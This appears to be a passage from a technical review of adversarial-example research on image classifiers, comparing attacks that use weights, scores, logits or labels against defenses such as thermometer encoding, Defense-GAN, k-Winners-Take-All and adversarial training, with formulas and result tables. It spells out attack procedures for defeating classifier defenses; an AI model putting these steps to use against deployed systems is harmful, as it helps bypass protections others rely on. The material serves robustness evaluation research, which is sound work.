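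A similar attack works on the cleaning chain. An attacker at 0.4 can query 0.2 and 0.6 and get outputs close to 0 and 1. The coin is harder to attack because its scores are random too. With one query at +0.03 and one at −0.03, the difference between the scores has the wrong sign a quarter of the time, so the attacker has to repeat the queries and average the results.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example for a whole network. Rounding an undefended classifier's logits very finely makes its gradients zero or undefined, but differences between its outputs remain as useful to an attacker as before. An attacker who has the weights could remove the rounding, but only if they notice it.

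Tramèr and colleagues also tested a real defense with this property, k-Winners-Take-All. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive. When they plotted the margin along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1 percent of the input. The gradient at a point therefore describes only the flat stretch around it, not the jumps nearby.

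At each of 100 steps, their attack averages over 20,000 random perturbations whose typical size equals the whole budget of 8/255. It cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 13.1 percent to 0, and from 50.0 to 0.16 percent for a version with adversarial training. The published formula averages gradients at the perturbed points, so the attack still needed the weights. The result supports the idea of measuring over a distance, but it doesn't test what an attacker could do with scores alone.

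### Breaking masked defenses with scores

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimization method from 1992. SPSA estimates the gradient of the logit margin as NES does, but perturbs the input with random plus and minus signs instead of Gaussian noise.

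SPSA broke two defenses whose robustness the usual tests had overestimated. The first figure in each row comes from a transfer attack built on the undefended network.

| Defense | Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |

On PixelDefend, SPSA did almost as well as Athalye and colleagues' attack, which used the model's weights and reduced accuracy to 9 percent at about the same perturbation budget. The two teams used different implementations, so the one-point gap means little. Uesato and colleagues also warn that each query to PixelDefend takes a lot of computation, and a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

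Their control was an adversarially trained network, which they did not suspect of masking gradients. The gradient attack did better against this network, with accuracy at 47 percent under projected gradient descent and 51 percent under SPSA. Only 0.2 percent of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. The advantage of reading outputs therefore came from the masking.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, extended the test to 13 defenses published in 2018 and 2019, nine on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, each under the rules of its own paper. NATTACK doesn't improve one image step by step. It looks for a whole cloud of images that the classifier tends to get wrong:

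1. Draw 300 random points around a center and turn each into an image within the perturbation budget.
2. Query the classifier with all 300 and compute each margin from the logarithms of the probabilities.
3. Subtract the average margin from each and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Move the center toward the points with low margins and away from the others.
5. Repeat up to 600 times, then draw images from the cloud until one fools the classifier.

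With the published settings, the sampled points differ from the center by up to about 0.05 per pixel value before clipping. This exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, so the points cover much of the allowed region at once. NATTACK clips every point before querying the classifier, while NES clips the image only after estimating a gradient. Li and colleagues found that NES did worse, probably because its gradient estimates are unreliable when the network isn't smooth.

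NATTACK matched or beat the best earlier attacks, including those that used the model's weights. Its only adjustment for particular defenses was tuning its step and sample sizes on the hardest cases. Athalye and colleagues had already broken several of the 13 defenses using the weights. Adversarial training was again among the defenses that held up best. NATTACK needed many queries, since 600 rounds of 300 come to 180,000 per image. A network trained to guess a good starting center often cut this to fewer than 100 rounds, but training it requires first running NATTACK on many other images.

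Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a similar result for the Square Attack on networks trained with logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits of paired images. Some of these networks looked robust against a single run of projected gradient descent, but the Square Attack did about as much damage as projected gradient descent restarted from many random points. The networks had gradients, but following them often failed to lead to an adversarial image.

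These defenses are now mainly of historical interest, and combining them with adversarial training did not make them useful. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30 percent accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack, compared with 47 percent for adversarial training alone. PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained network more robust. Masking gradients can make adversarial training worse because the attacks used in training also rely on those gradients, so they become weak.

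### When the attacker with less access wins

An attacker who has the weights can also compute the scores, so the best attack with the weights must be at least as good as the best attack with only the scores, given the same perturbation budget. If an attack with only the scores does better in an experiment, the experimenters ran a poor attack with the weights, and the robustness they measured with that attack is too high.

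Thermometer encoding failed this check in the paper that introduced it. With adversarial training, it kept 80 percent accuracy under a gradient attack with full access to the classifier, but adversarial images made on a different network, without access to it, cut accuracy to 67 percent. The later result of 30 percent shows that the true accuracy was lower still, so the check can reveal that a result is wrong but not by how much.

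Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs: one large step works better than many small ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the attack's success rate does not rise with the perturbation budget, and the success rate stays below 100 percent even when the budget is unlimited.

Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble defense using error-correcting codes, which had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no ten-class classifier could do much better than chance. The inflated accuracy came from a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. Removing that chain, along with using a better loss and repeated runs, cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57 percent to under 5 percent.

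Every attack misses some images, so it is not alarming if the weaker attacker succeeds on a few where the stronger one fails. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail.

### When the attacker with less access fails

The check can show that a defense is vulnerable, but it can't show that the defense is robust. An adversarial example proves vulnerability however the attacker found it. If a score-based or transfer attack also fails, the defense may be robust, or both attacks may be weak. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true vulnerability and what a given attack finds the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

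Transfer attacks are especially easy to withstand. The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans images before classification, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defense they faced. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, it kept 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack. Its gradients weren't masked, and projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0.

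The k-Winners-Take-All paper had also relied on transfer attacks, treating them as the strongest available without the weights. Tramèr and colleagues answer that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can't refute a defense that claims only 50 percent accuracy.

Score-based attacks struggle against randomness. ME-Net, for example, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its inventors reported that it withstood both SPSA and the label-only Boundary Attack, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do badly against randomized defenses in general. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, ME-Net's accuracy fell from 35 to 15 percent, and the adversarially trained version's fell from 50 to 32 percent.

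Testing with an attacker who doesn't know about the defense can mislead in the same way. Uesato and colleagues examined a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns low probability. The detector caught 99.7 percent of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about it, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary images. When the attacker included the image's probability in the attack's objective, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

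Mixup Inference, which blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the resulting logits, shows how little such a test can be worth even when the inventors add a better one:

| Attack on CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the defense | 63.4% |
| Adaptive attack by the inventors | about 57% |
| Adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% |
| Same network without the defense | 42.5% |

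The defense had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues already saw the small gap between the first two rows as a warning, because an attack that accounts for the defense should normally do much better than one that ignores it. The defense's inventors had averaged the results of several failed attacks, whereas the better attack averaged the gradients at each step.

Mixup Inference was one of 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, although almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This applies to score-based attacks too, so a score-based test is a useful check on a gradient attack but can't replace a test designed for the specific defense.

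### What queried labels achieve

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defenses against an attacker who has the training images but sees only the labels the classifier returns. He sends the images to the defended classifier and trains a substitute model on the labels he gets back. He then uses the substitute's gradients to shift each image slightly, labels the new images the same way, and trains again on the whole collection. The collection doubles between rounds, so if he starts with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the fourth round of training uses 400,000 labeled images. Finally, he creates adversarial images against the substitute and tries them on the defended classifier.

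For comparison, a second attacker trains a substitute on the original labels without querying the defense. The table gives accuracy under the attack that worked best against the undefended network, a version of projected gradient descent with momentum. Images that a defense flags as adversarial count as correct.

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy without attack | Attacker makes no queries | Attacker queries labels |
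|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 87.5% | 38.5% | 13.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| Distribution classifier | 83.2% | 40.0% | 24.9% |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 36.4% | 34.3% |
| Feature distillation | 71.3% | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| Random transforms (four) | 75.1% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% |
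| Buffer zones (eight networks) | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% |

Labels helped the attacker most against k-Winners-Take-All, where they cut accuracy by another 25 points and left the defended network less accurate than the undefended one. Part of that drop may come from the extra images, since only an attacker with queries can have them labeled. Querying made almost no difference against ComDefend, feature distillation and the random transforms.

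Mahmood and colleagues conclude that seven of the nine defenses improve accuracy by less than 25 points over no defense. The defense that did clearly best, buffer zones, rejects an image unless several networks agree on its label. Three of the study's authors had helped invent it, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points. The attacker discarded every image that buffer zones rejected, and Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could have learned from the rejections.

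The attack depends heavily on the training images. With only 1 percent of them, it left the undefended network at 79.3 percent accuracy and k-Winners-Take-All at 77.5 percent. Label-only attacks such as RayS and HopSkipJump need no training data, but Mahmood and colleagues excluded all attacks that search by querying the target directly, because a little randomness can stop them. That reason doesn't apply to five of the nine defenses, which don't randomize their input.

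Four of the nine also appear in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Attacks that used the weights reduced the accuracy of each to less than 5 percent, though the perturbation budget for ensemble diversity was only 0.01. Accuracy fell to 0 for The Odds Are Odd, a detector that adds noise to the input and measures how the logits change. Someone who had tested it only with substitutes trained on labels would have measured 57.8 percent and might have concluded that the defense worked. Those substitutes learned from one class name per image, whereas logits would have provided ten numbers.

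## Training a substitute model on a defended classifier's logits

In 2018, Hashemi and colleagues introduced stochastic substitute training, an attack that trains substitutes on logits instead of labels. Against four defenses that mask gradients, it found adversarial examples for 80 to 100 percent of the images they tried. Two attacks that don't use logits did much worse, and Hashemi and colleagues credit the difference to "the minimal extra visibility (the logits)". But the attacks also differed in training data, number of queries and search method, and a substitute trained without one defense's logits still defeated that defense.

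### How the substitute learns

The attacker starts with the images he wants to alter.

1. He makes several copies of each image and adds random noise to them, with a wider range for each new copy.
2. He sends the noisy copies to the target and records the logits.
3. He trains a substitute network to reproduce these logits.
4. He computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target.

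The substitute's training loss is the average squared difference between the two networks' logits:

loss = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Z′ⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) ]²

Here Z is the target's logits, Z′ is the substitute's logits, rᵢ is the noise in the i-th copy, N is the number of copies, and K is the number of classes.

Faint noise rarely changes the label, but it shifts the logits, so the substitute learns how the target's scores vary around each image. The attacker mixes several noise levels because he doesn't know how robust the target is. With only faint noise, the perturbations he finds might be too weak for a robust target, while with only strong noise they might be larger than necessary.

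Fitting by squared error also smooths out defenses that spoil gradients. The staircase classifier's margin is flat except for a drop of 0.2 every 0.01. If the attacker samples it at random points between −0.05 and 0.05 and fits a smooth curve, the curve runs close to the line 1.5 − 20x, which has the slope the attack needs. The coin-tossing classifier's samples lie on two lines, and squared error pulls the fit toward their average, which is again 1.5 − 20x. The substitute is an ordinary network, so the attacker can compute its gradient exactly.

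### Attacking the substitute and checking on the target

For the attack on the substitute, Hashemi and colleagues use a loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for attackers who have the weights. If t is the class the attacker aims for, the main part of the loss is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z′ᵢ(x′) − Z′ₜ(x′), −κ )

The difference inside the outer maximum is the lead of the strongest other class over t, and it becomes negative when t takes the lead. The constant κ, which is zero or more, sets how far t must lead before the attack stops pushing. The attacker minimizes

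c · ‖x′ − x‖₂ + f(x′)

so a smaller c allows a larger perturbation. (Carlini and Wagner square the distance and multiply f by c instead, which reverses the effect of c.)

Suppose the substitute's logits are 5.0 for cat and 3.5 for dog, and the attacker wants the image classified as dog. f starts at 1.5. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as dog's logit equals cat's. But the target's boundary between cat and dog differs from the substitute's, so an image that barely crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the target's. With κ = 2, the attack continues until dog leads by 2 on the substitute, which makes the target more likely to classify the image as dog too but requires a larger perturbation.

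The attacker takes 300 or 600 small steps and tries the image on the target after each one. He keeps lowering c until the target first misclassifies the image. Each time he finds an adversarial image that is the closest so far to the original, he saves it and raises c to look for a closer one. After the last step he raises κ and starts again, for three runs in all. The loss pushes the image toward a particular class, usually the one the target ranks second, but any wrong label counts as success.

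The attacker uses the logits to train the substitute, but these checks require only the target's label or, for a detector, its decision to accept or reject the image.

Hashemi and colleagues measured the benefit of the noise on an undefended MNIST network. They made 2,100 copies of each of 100 images and trained one substitute on noisy copies and another on unchanged ones.

| Attack on 100 MNIST images | Average L2 perturbation |
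|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack with the target's weights | 1.25 |
| Substitute trained with noise | 1.57 |
| Substitute trained without noise | 3.10 |

Without the weights, the attacker needed a perturbation only about a quarter larger. Both substitutes were trained on logits, so the twofold difference between them is due only to the choice of inputs. The substitute without noise was trained on just 100 different images, repeated, while the other was trained on 210,000.

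### The four defenses

Random feature nullification sets a random half of the pixels to zero before every classification, so the gradient changes from one query to the next. Its inventors reported that it resisted 71.44 percent of adversarial images when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.25. Hashemi and colleagues found no published code, so they trained their own version on MNIST. Since the same image can get different labels on different queries, they classified each adversarial image 100 times and counted it as a success only if the network was wrong more than 50, 70 or 90 times. The attack succeeded on 94, 92 and 75 percent of images at these three thresholds within an L∞ budget of 0.25, and on every image without a budget.

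Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of k zeros and ones, in which the digit at position j is 1 if the value is at least j/k. With ten digits, 0.33 becomes 1110000000. So does every other value from 0.30 up to 0.40, which is why a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is useless. Hashemi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Athalye and colleagues had trained, which combines the encoding with adversarial training. They used up to four substitutes, each trained on noise of a different strength:

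| Substitutes | Training queries | Success rate | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (four versions) | 80,000 | 96–99% | 3.45–3.54 |
| Two (two combinations) | 160,000 | 99% | 2.96–3.14 |
| Four | 320,000 | 100% | 2.79 |

Hashemi and colleagues suspect that each substitute matches the target best around different images, so several together cover more images. The extra queries may be just as important, since the researchers didn't train a single substitute on all 320,000 noisy images for comparison.

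A success rate of 100 percent means little when the attacker can change the image without limit, so the size of the perturbation is a better measure. An L2 norm of 2.79 is large. Most tests on CIFAR-10 use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 norm of at most √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. Even if spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of 2.79 would change each value by almost 13/255. The result can't be compared with the 30 percent accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, because they used the 8/255 budget. Hashemi and colleagues did not run an L2 attack on this network using its weights, so it is unclear how close 2.79 is to the smallest perturbation that would work.

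SafetyNet adds a detector alongside the classifier. The detector rounds the activations of a late layer to a few levels and passes them to a support vector machine, which gives the attacker no useful gradient in this arrangement. SafetyNet also rejects an image if its second-highest probability is more than a quarter of its highest. The highest logit must therefore exceed the second-highest by at least ln 4, or about 1.4, so an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is rejected.

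Against SafetyNet, the attacker trained two substitutes on the classifier's logits and another on the detector's scores. The detector's substitute took raw pixels as input because the attacker didn't know which layer the real detector uses. An image counted as adversarial only if it fooled the classifier and passed both tests. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 MNIST images, with an average L2 perturbation of 3.37. SafetyNet's inventors had not published their code either, so this attack was also tested on a reconstruction.

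Defense-GAN relies on a generator, a network that turns random vectors into realistic digits. For each incoming image, the defense picks ten random vectors and adjusts each one over 200 steps of gradient descent to make the generated digit resemble the image. The classifier receives only the digit closest to the image. If even that digit differs too much from the image, the defense rejects the image as adversarial.

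Attacks using four substitutes trained on Defense-GAN's logits fooled it on 12 of 15 images (80 percent), with an average perturbation of 4.00. Hashemi and colleagues kept the test small because every query takes 2,000 steps of gradient descent. They suspect the generator removes much of the added noise, so many different noisy copies of an image produce almost the same logits and the substitutes have little to learn from.

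Their second attack on Defense-GAN did not use its logits. They trained one substitute on noisy test images with the true labels, drawing fresh noise for each of 20 passes through the data, and used the defense only to check candidates. To save time, they checked each candidate first on a faster version of the defense, whereas an outside attacker would have to run every check on the real one. The attack succeeded on all 100 images, each of which had to fool the defense three times in a row, with an average perturbation of 3.23.

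Perturbations above 3 are large for MNIST, where some images of different digits are less than 3 apart, but a perturbation of that size doesn't necessarily make a digit unreadable.

### The number of queries

Hashemi and colleagues don't report how many queries their attacks took, but the number can be estimated from their set-up. Seven noisy copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images come to 70,000 queries for random feature nullification. Eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set come to 80,000 for each substitute against thermometer encoding. The checks add up to 900 queries per attacked image on MNIST and up to 1,800 on CIFAR-10.

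The attack on thermometer encoding with four substitutes therefore took at most 500,000 queries for 100 images, or 5,000 per image, which is within the range usually allowed for score-based attacks. An attacker altering all 10,000 images could reuse the same four substitutes, which would bring the training queries down to 32 per image. Most of the queries would then be checks.

Random feature nullification could require far more queries. If the attacker classifies each candidate 100 times to judge it, 900 candidates take 90,000 queries, so attacking one image would take more queries than training the substitute.

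### Two attacks without logits

The first of the two attacks that Hashemi and colleagues used for comparison trains its substitute on labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed it for an attacker with very few images. As in the label-trained attack of Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker alternates between training the substitute on the target's labels and using its gradients to make new images for the target to label. Each old image x gives one new image:

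x_new = x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ F_y(x) )

where y is the label from the target, F_y is the substitute's output for that class and λ is the step size. This moves the image in the direction that affects the substitute's answer most. Starting from n images, ρ rounds take about n · 2^ρ queries. When training is finished, the attacker runs a single step of the fast gradient sign method on the substitute.

Such a substitute can be useful without being accurate. Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on a commercial digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. A substitute whose training set was expanded from 150 MNIST images recognized only 81.20 percent of digits, but its adversarial images, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, misled MetaMind's network 84.24 percent of the time. The attack still succeeded 78.72 percent of the time when it started with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop.

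The other attack makes no queries during its search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that images computed on one network almost never made another network output a chosen class. They did better with images that fool several networks at once. The attacker minimizes

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ Fᵢ,ₜ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

where Fᵢ,ₜ is the probability that the i-th network gives to the chosen class, the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and d measures the size of the perturbation. In this formula λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the perturbation small.

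Hashemi and colleagues started the label-trained attack from 150 images and ran it for six rounds. For the other attack they trained four networks on the full training set. These are the highest success rates they report for each defense, with the average L2 perturbation in parentheses and random feature nullification judged at its lowest threshold:

| Defense | Substitute trained on logits | Substitute trained on labels | Four networks, no queries |
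|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification | 100% (2.13) | 47% (5.15) | 93% (6.31) |
| Thermometer encoding | 100% (2.79) | 69% (13.12) | 39% (7.47) |
| SafetyNet | 98% (3.37) | 0% | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN | 80% (4.00) | 7% (6.25) | 18% (6.33) |

Under the same L∞ budget of 0.25, the substitute trained on labels defeated random feature nullification on 47, 33 and 20 percent of images at the three thresholds, compared with 94, 92 and 75 percent for the substitute trained on logits. The 69 percent success rate against thermometer encoding was measured at a budget of 64/255, at which Hashemi and colleagues found the images hard to recognize. At 8/255, the rate was 1 percent.

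Attacks built on several networks are still unreliable against defended classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested a basic version, built on four networks, against a range of targets. The attack succeeded on 43.4 percent of images against an adversarially trained network and on 20.6 percent against DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model, much as Defense-GAN does. It succeeded on only 32.2 percent against an undefended vision transformer, a type of network unlike the four. A low success rate may therefore reflect a difference in network type as much as a good defense.

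### Other explanations for the gap

The logits were only one of many advantages that stochastic substitute training had over the other two attacks:

| | Substitute trained on logits | Substitute trained on labels | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to start from | 10,000, including those attacked | 150 | 50,000 or 60,000 |
| Training queries | 70,000 to 320,000 | At most 9,600 | None |
| Search on the local model | Up to 1,800 steps | One step | 300 steps |
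| Candidates tried on the target | Up to 1,800 per image | One per budget | One per value of λ |
| Knowledge of a detector | Yes | No | No |

The label-trained attack was too weak to show how much labels help an attacker. Against random feature nullification, the attacker who made no queries succeeded on 84 percent of images with an average perturbation of 3.52, while the label-trained substitute succeeded less often and with larger perturbations. Against thermometer encoding, with perturbations of about 5.1 in both cases, the attacker who made no queries succeeded on 25 percent of images and the label-trained substitute on 14 percent. Access to labels can't make an attacker worse off, so the likely cause is the shortage of images for training the substitute. The results of Mahmood and colleagues are consistent with this, since their label-trained substitute did far less damage when the attacker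 had only 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images. That is 500 images, more than three times as many as Hashemi and colleagues allowed.

The comparison on detectors confounds access to logits with knowledge of the defense. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the label-trained substitute fooled Defense-GAN's classifier on 92 of 100 images, but the detector caught all of them. The attacker with logits knew about the detector and discarded any candidate it flagged, which an attacker who sees only labels and rejections could also do.

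Trying hundreds of candidates on the target is a large advantage in itself. If each of 100 candidates had an independent 3 percent chance of fooling the target, at least one would succeed 95 percent of the time. Successive candidates are too similar for that calculation to hold exactly, but it illustrates how unfair it is to compare the best of 900 attempts with a single attempt.

The most direct evidence that logits were not always necessary comes from two attacks on Defense-GAN. The attack with four networks and the second attack by Hashemi and colleagues both used local models trained on ordinary labels. The four-network attack succeeded on at most 18 percent of images, while the Hashemi attack succeeded on 100 percent with about half the perturbation. Neither attacker read any logits, so the difference must come from the noise in the training images, the repeated search and the checks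 on the target.

The second attack also comes close to a label-only version of stochastic substitute training. Defense-GAN's classifier classified 97 percent of the test images correctly, so an attacker who queried it with slightly noisy copies would mostly have received the true labels. This doesn't prove that labels work better than logits against Defense-GAN, because the attack with logits used fewer noisy images for training, and 15 test images are too few for a precise comparison.

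Hashemi and colleagues also didn't test label-only attacks that follow the decision boundary, although the Boundary Attack already existed and HopSkipJump appeared the following year. Thermometer encoding isn't random, so such an attack would get consistent labels. With 5,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump found small perturbations on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. We don't know whether it could get below 2.79 on this defended network, but if it could, the attacker would not have needed the logits. They also didn't test a score-based attack such as NES, which uses the same logits without a substitute.

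### How to isolate the value of logits

A fair experiment would give three attackers the same defended network, images, training data and number of queries. They would also use the same substitute architecture and the same method of searching for adversarial images. One attacker would record logits, another probabilities at the precision a real service returns, and the third only labels. The experimenter would compare their success rates at a range of perturbation budgets and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

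Each attacker should run once checking its attempts on the target and once without checking. If checking shrinks the gap between the attacker with logits and the one with labels, logits mainly help to make a good first guess. If the gap stays, the substitute trained on logits keeps its advantage however often the attacker tries.

Choosing training inputs fairly is harder. Noisy copies suit an attacker who sees logits, but one who sees only labels would do better querying inputs near the decision boundary. The experiment therefore needs two versions. In the first, all attackers send the same inputs, which measures how much information the outputs contain. In the second, each attacker chooses the inputs that suit him best, which measures how much he gains from the outputs.

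The comparison should also include HopSkipJump and NES, with the same total number of queries, because an attacker does not have to use a substitute.

### Later comparisons on undefended classifiers

Later comparisons of substitutes trained on scores and on labels come closer to this experiment, although their targets were undefended. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who has no images. A generator produces images on which the target and the substitute disagree, and the attacker trains the substitute on the target's outputs for those images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses images from a public image generator, prompted with "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It allows 150,000 queries whether the target returns labels or scores.

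The table gives untargeted success rates. The iterative attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. TEBA is an older method that Shi and colleagues included for comparison.

| Method and target | Attack on the substitute | Trained on labels | Trained on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, MNIST | Iterative | 64.61% | 96.36% |
| DaST, CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 28.42% | 59.71% |
| DaST, digit classifier on Microsoft Azure | Iterative | 98.35% | 96.42% |
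| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 70.79% | 98.68% |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Single step | 63.54% | 63.95% |
| TEBA, CIFAR-10 | Iterative | 55.43% | 56.83% |

Scores usually helped, by between less than one percentage point and more than 30. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, they made almost no difference to a single-step attack but added 28 points to an iterative one. Hashemi and colleagues' label-trained baseline used a single step, so logits might not have improved it much. The 98.68 percent figure needs confirmation, however, because all six success rates that Shi and colleagues give for their method with scores on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, are exactly one point higher than those on CIFAR-10. Separate experiments would be unlikely to produce such a uniform difference.

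The attack succeeded slightly more often with labels than with probabilities on the Azure classifier, a simple tutorial model with 91.93 percent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the substitute trained on probabilities. Success leveled off after about 2 million queries with probabilities and 20 million with labels, so the label-only attack needed about ten times as many queries to reach its best result.

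The substitute's architecture can matter as much as the feedback. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with probabilities, Zhou and colleagues attacked a VGG-16. Their success rate was 31.70 percent with a ResNet-18 substitute, 59.71 percent with a ResNet-50, and 93.13 percent with a VGG-13, which closely resembles the target. Comparing logits with labels on a single substitute architecture could therefore give a misleading picture of both.

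There is much more evidence on how well substitutes copy the target than on how well they help to attack it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that every paper comparing probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced better copies. The papers measured accuracy or fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the substitute and the target agree.

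A more accurate substitute does not always produce more successful attacks. Papernot and colleagues found no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and the success of its adversarial images on traffic signs. The ResNet-50 substitute that Zhou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified only 25 percent of images correctly, yet its attacks fooled the target 59.71 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues did find that accuracy and attack success both rose with the number of queries. During the initial training on generated images, however, attack success peaked within the first five passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy kept rising.

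## How much scores add against adversarially trained classifiers

Most of the defenses in the previous two sections made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but did not remove them, so an attacker who read the model's outputs could still find them. Adversarial training removes many of them. Against the best-known adversarially trained networks, attackers who saw scores have lowered accuracy almost as much as attackers who had the weights. Attackers who saw labels alone have done only slightly worse, provided they could make tens of thousands of queries.

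### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested optimizations:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The owner then adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small, which is the outer problem. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the owner approximates it by running projected gradient descent on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the results. With a seven-step attack, each update takes about eight passes through the network instead of one.

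The one-pixel classifier used earlier to explain masked gradients also shows how adversarial training differs from masking. Its margin was 1.5 − 20x, so the label flips once x passes 0.075. With a budget of 0.1, every x between 0.075 and 0.1 is an adversarial example, and rounding the input removes almost none of them. If adversarial training lowers the slope so that the margin becomes 1.5 − 10x, the label flips at 0.15, which is outside the budget, and the smallest margin an attacker can reach is 0.5. Access to weights, scores or labels then doesn't help the attacker, because there are no adversarial examples within the budget.

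Adversarial training leaves some images with no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, but others still have them. For those images, the attacker's access to model outputs affects only how quickly he finds one. With unlimited time, he could find one using labels alone by trying every permitted image. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 permits up to 17 levels for each of 3,072 pixel values, or up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so in practice an attack's success depends on its speed.

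The largest drop in accuracy from an attack that uses the model's weights is an estimate of the most any attacker can achieve. The true maximum may be higher, because gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples. Attackers with less access can be compared by the share of this drop they achieve. For example, if an attack that uses the weights lowers accuracy from 87 to 47 percent and one that uses only scores lowers it to 67 percent, the score attack achieves half the drop.

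### The same networks under different levels of access

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 classifiers. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks were adversarially trained, one with Mądry and colleagues' method and one with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on ordinary images. The score-based attacks could make up to 20,000 queries per image. Chen and Gu tested RayS on networks trained with the same two methods, using 1,000 images and up to 40,000 queries.

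The table shows each network's accuracy under the most damaging attack at each level of access. All the networks are Wide ResNets, and the L∞ budget is 8/255, or 0.031.

| Network and test | No attack | Weights | Scores | Labels | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Dong and colleagues | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | – | 70.0% |
| TRADES, Dong and colleagues | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | – | 70.5% |
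| Adversarial training, Chen and Gu | 87.4% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.0% | – |
| TRADES, Chen and Gu | 85.4% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% | – |

In every row, the success rate of attacks that use scores is within one percentage point of that of attacks that use weights. In the second row the score attacks do a point better, which means the gradient attacks in that test were slightly too weak. Restricting the attacker to labels lowered the success rate by another 3.1 points on one network and 1.2 on the other, but RayS, which uses only labels, still reached 91 and 93 percent of the ceiling. Hiding these networks' scores would have protected between one and three images in a hundred.

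Transfer attacks reached only about half the ceiling, even though Dong and colleagues chose favorable local models. They attacked each of the two networks with images made on the other, because images made on less robust networks rarely fooled either.

The choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice between scores and weights. With the same scores and 20,000 queries each, NES reduced the first network's accuracy to 65.5 percent, SPSA to 61.1 and NATTACK to 48.6. All three had reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0, so a test on that network alone would have shown no difference between them. NES used 200 queries for each gradient estimate, so it could take only 100 steps, and it probed the image with very faint patterns, while NATTACK sampled much more widely.

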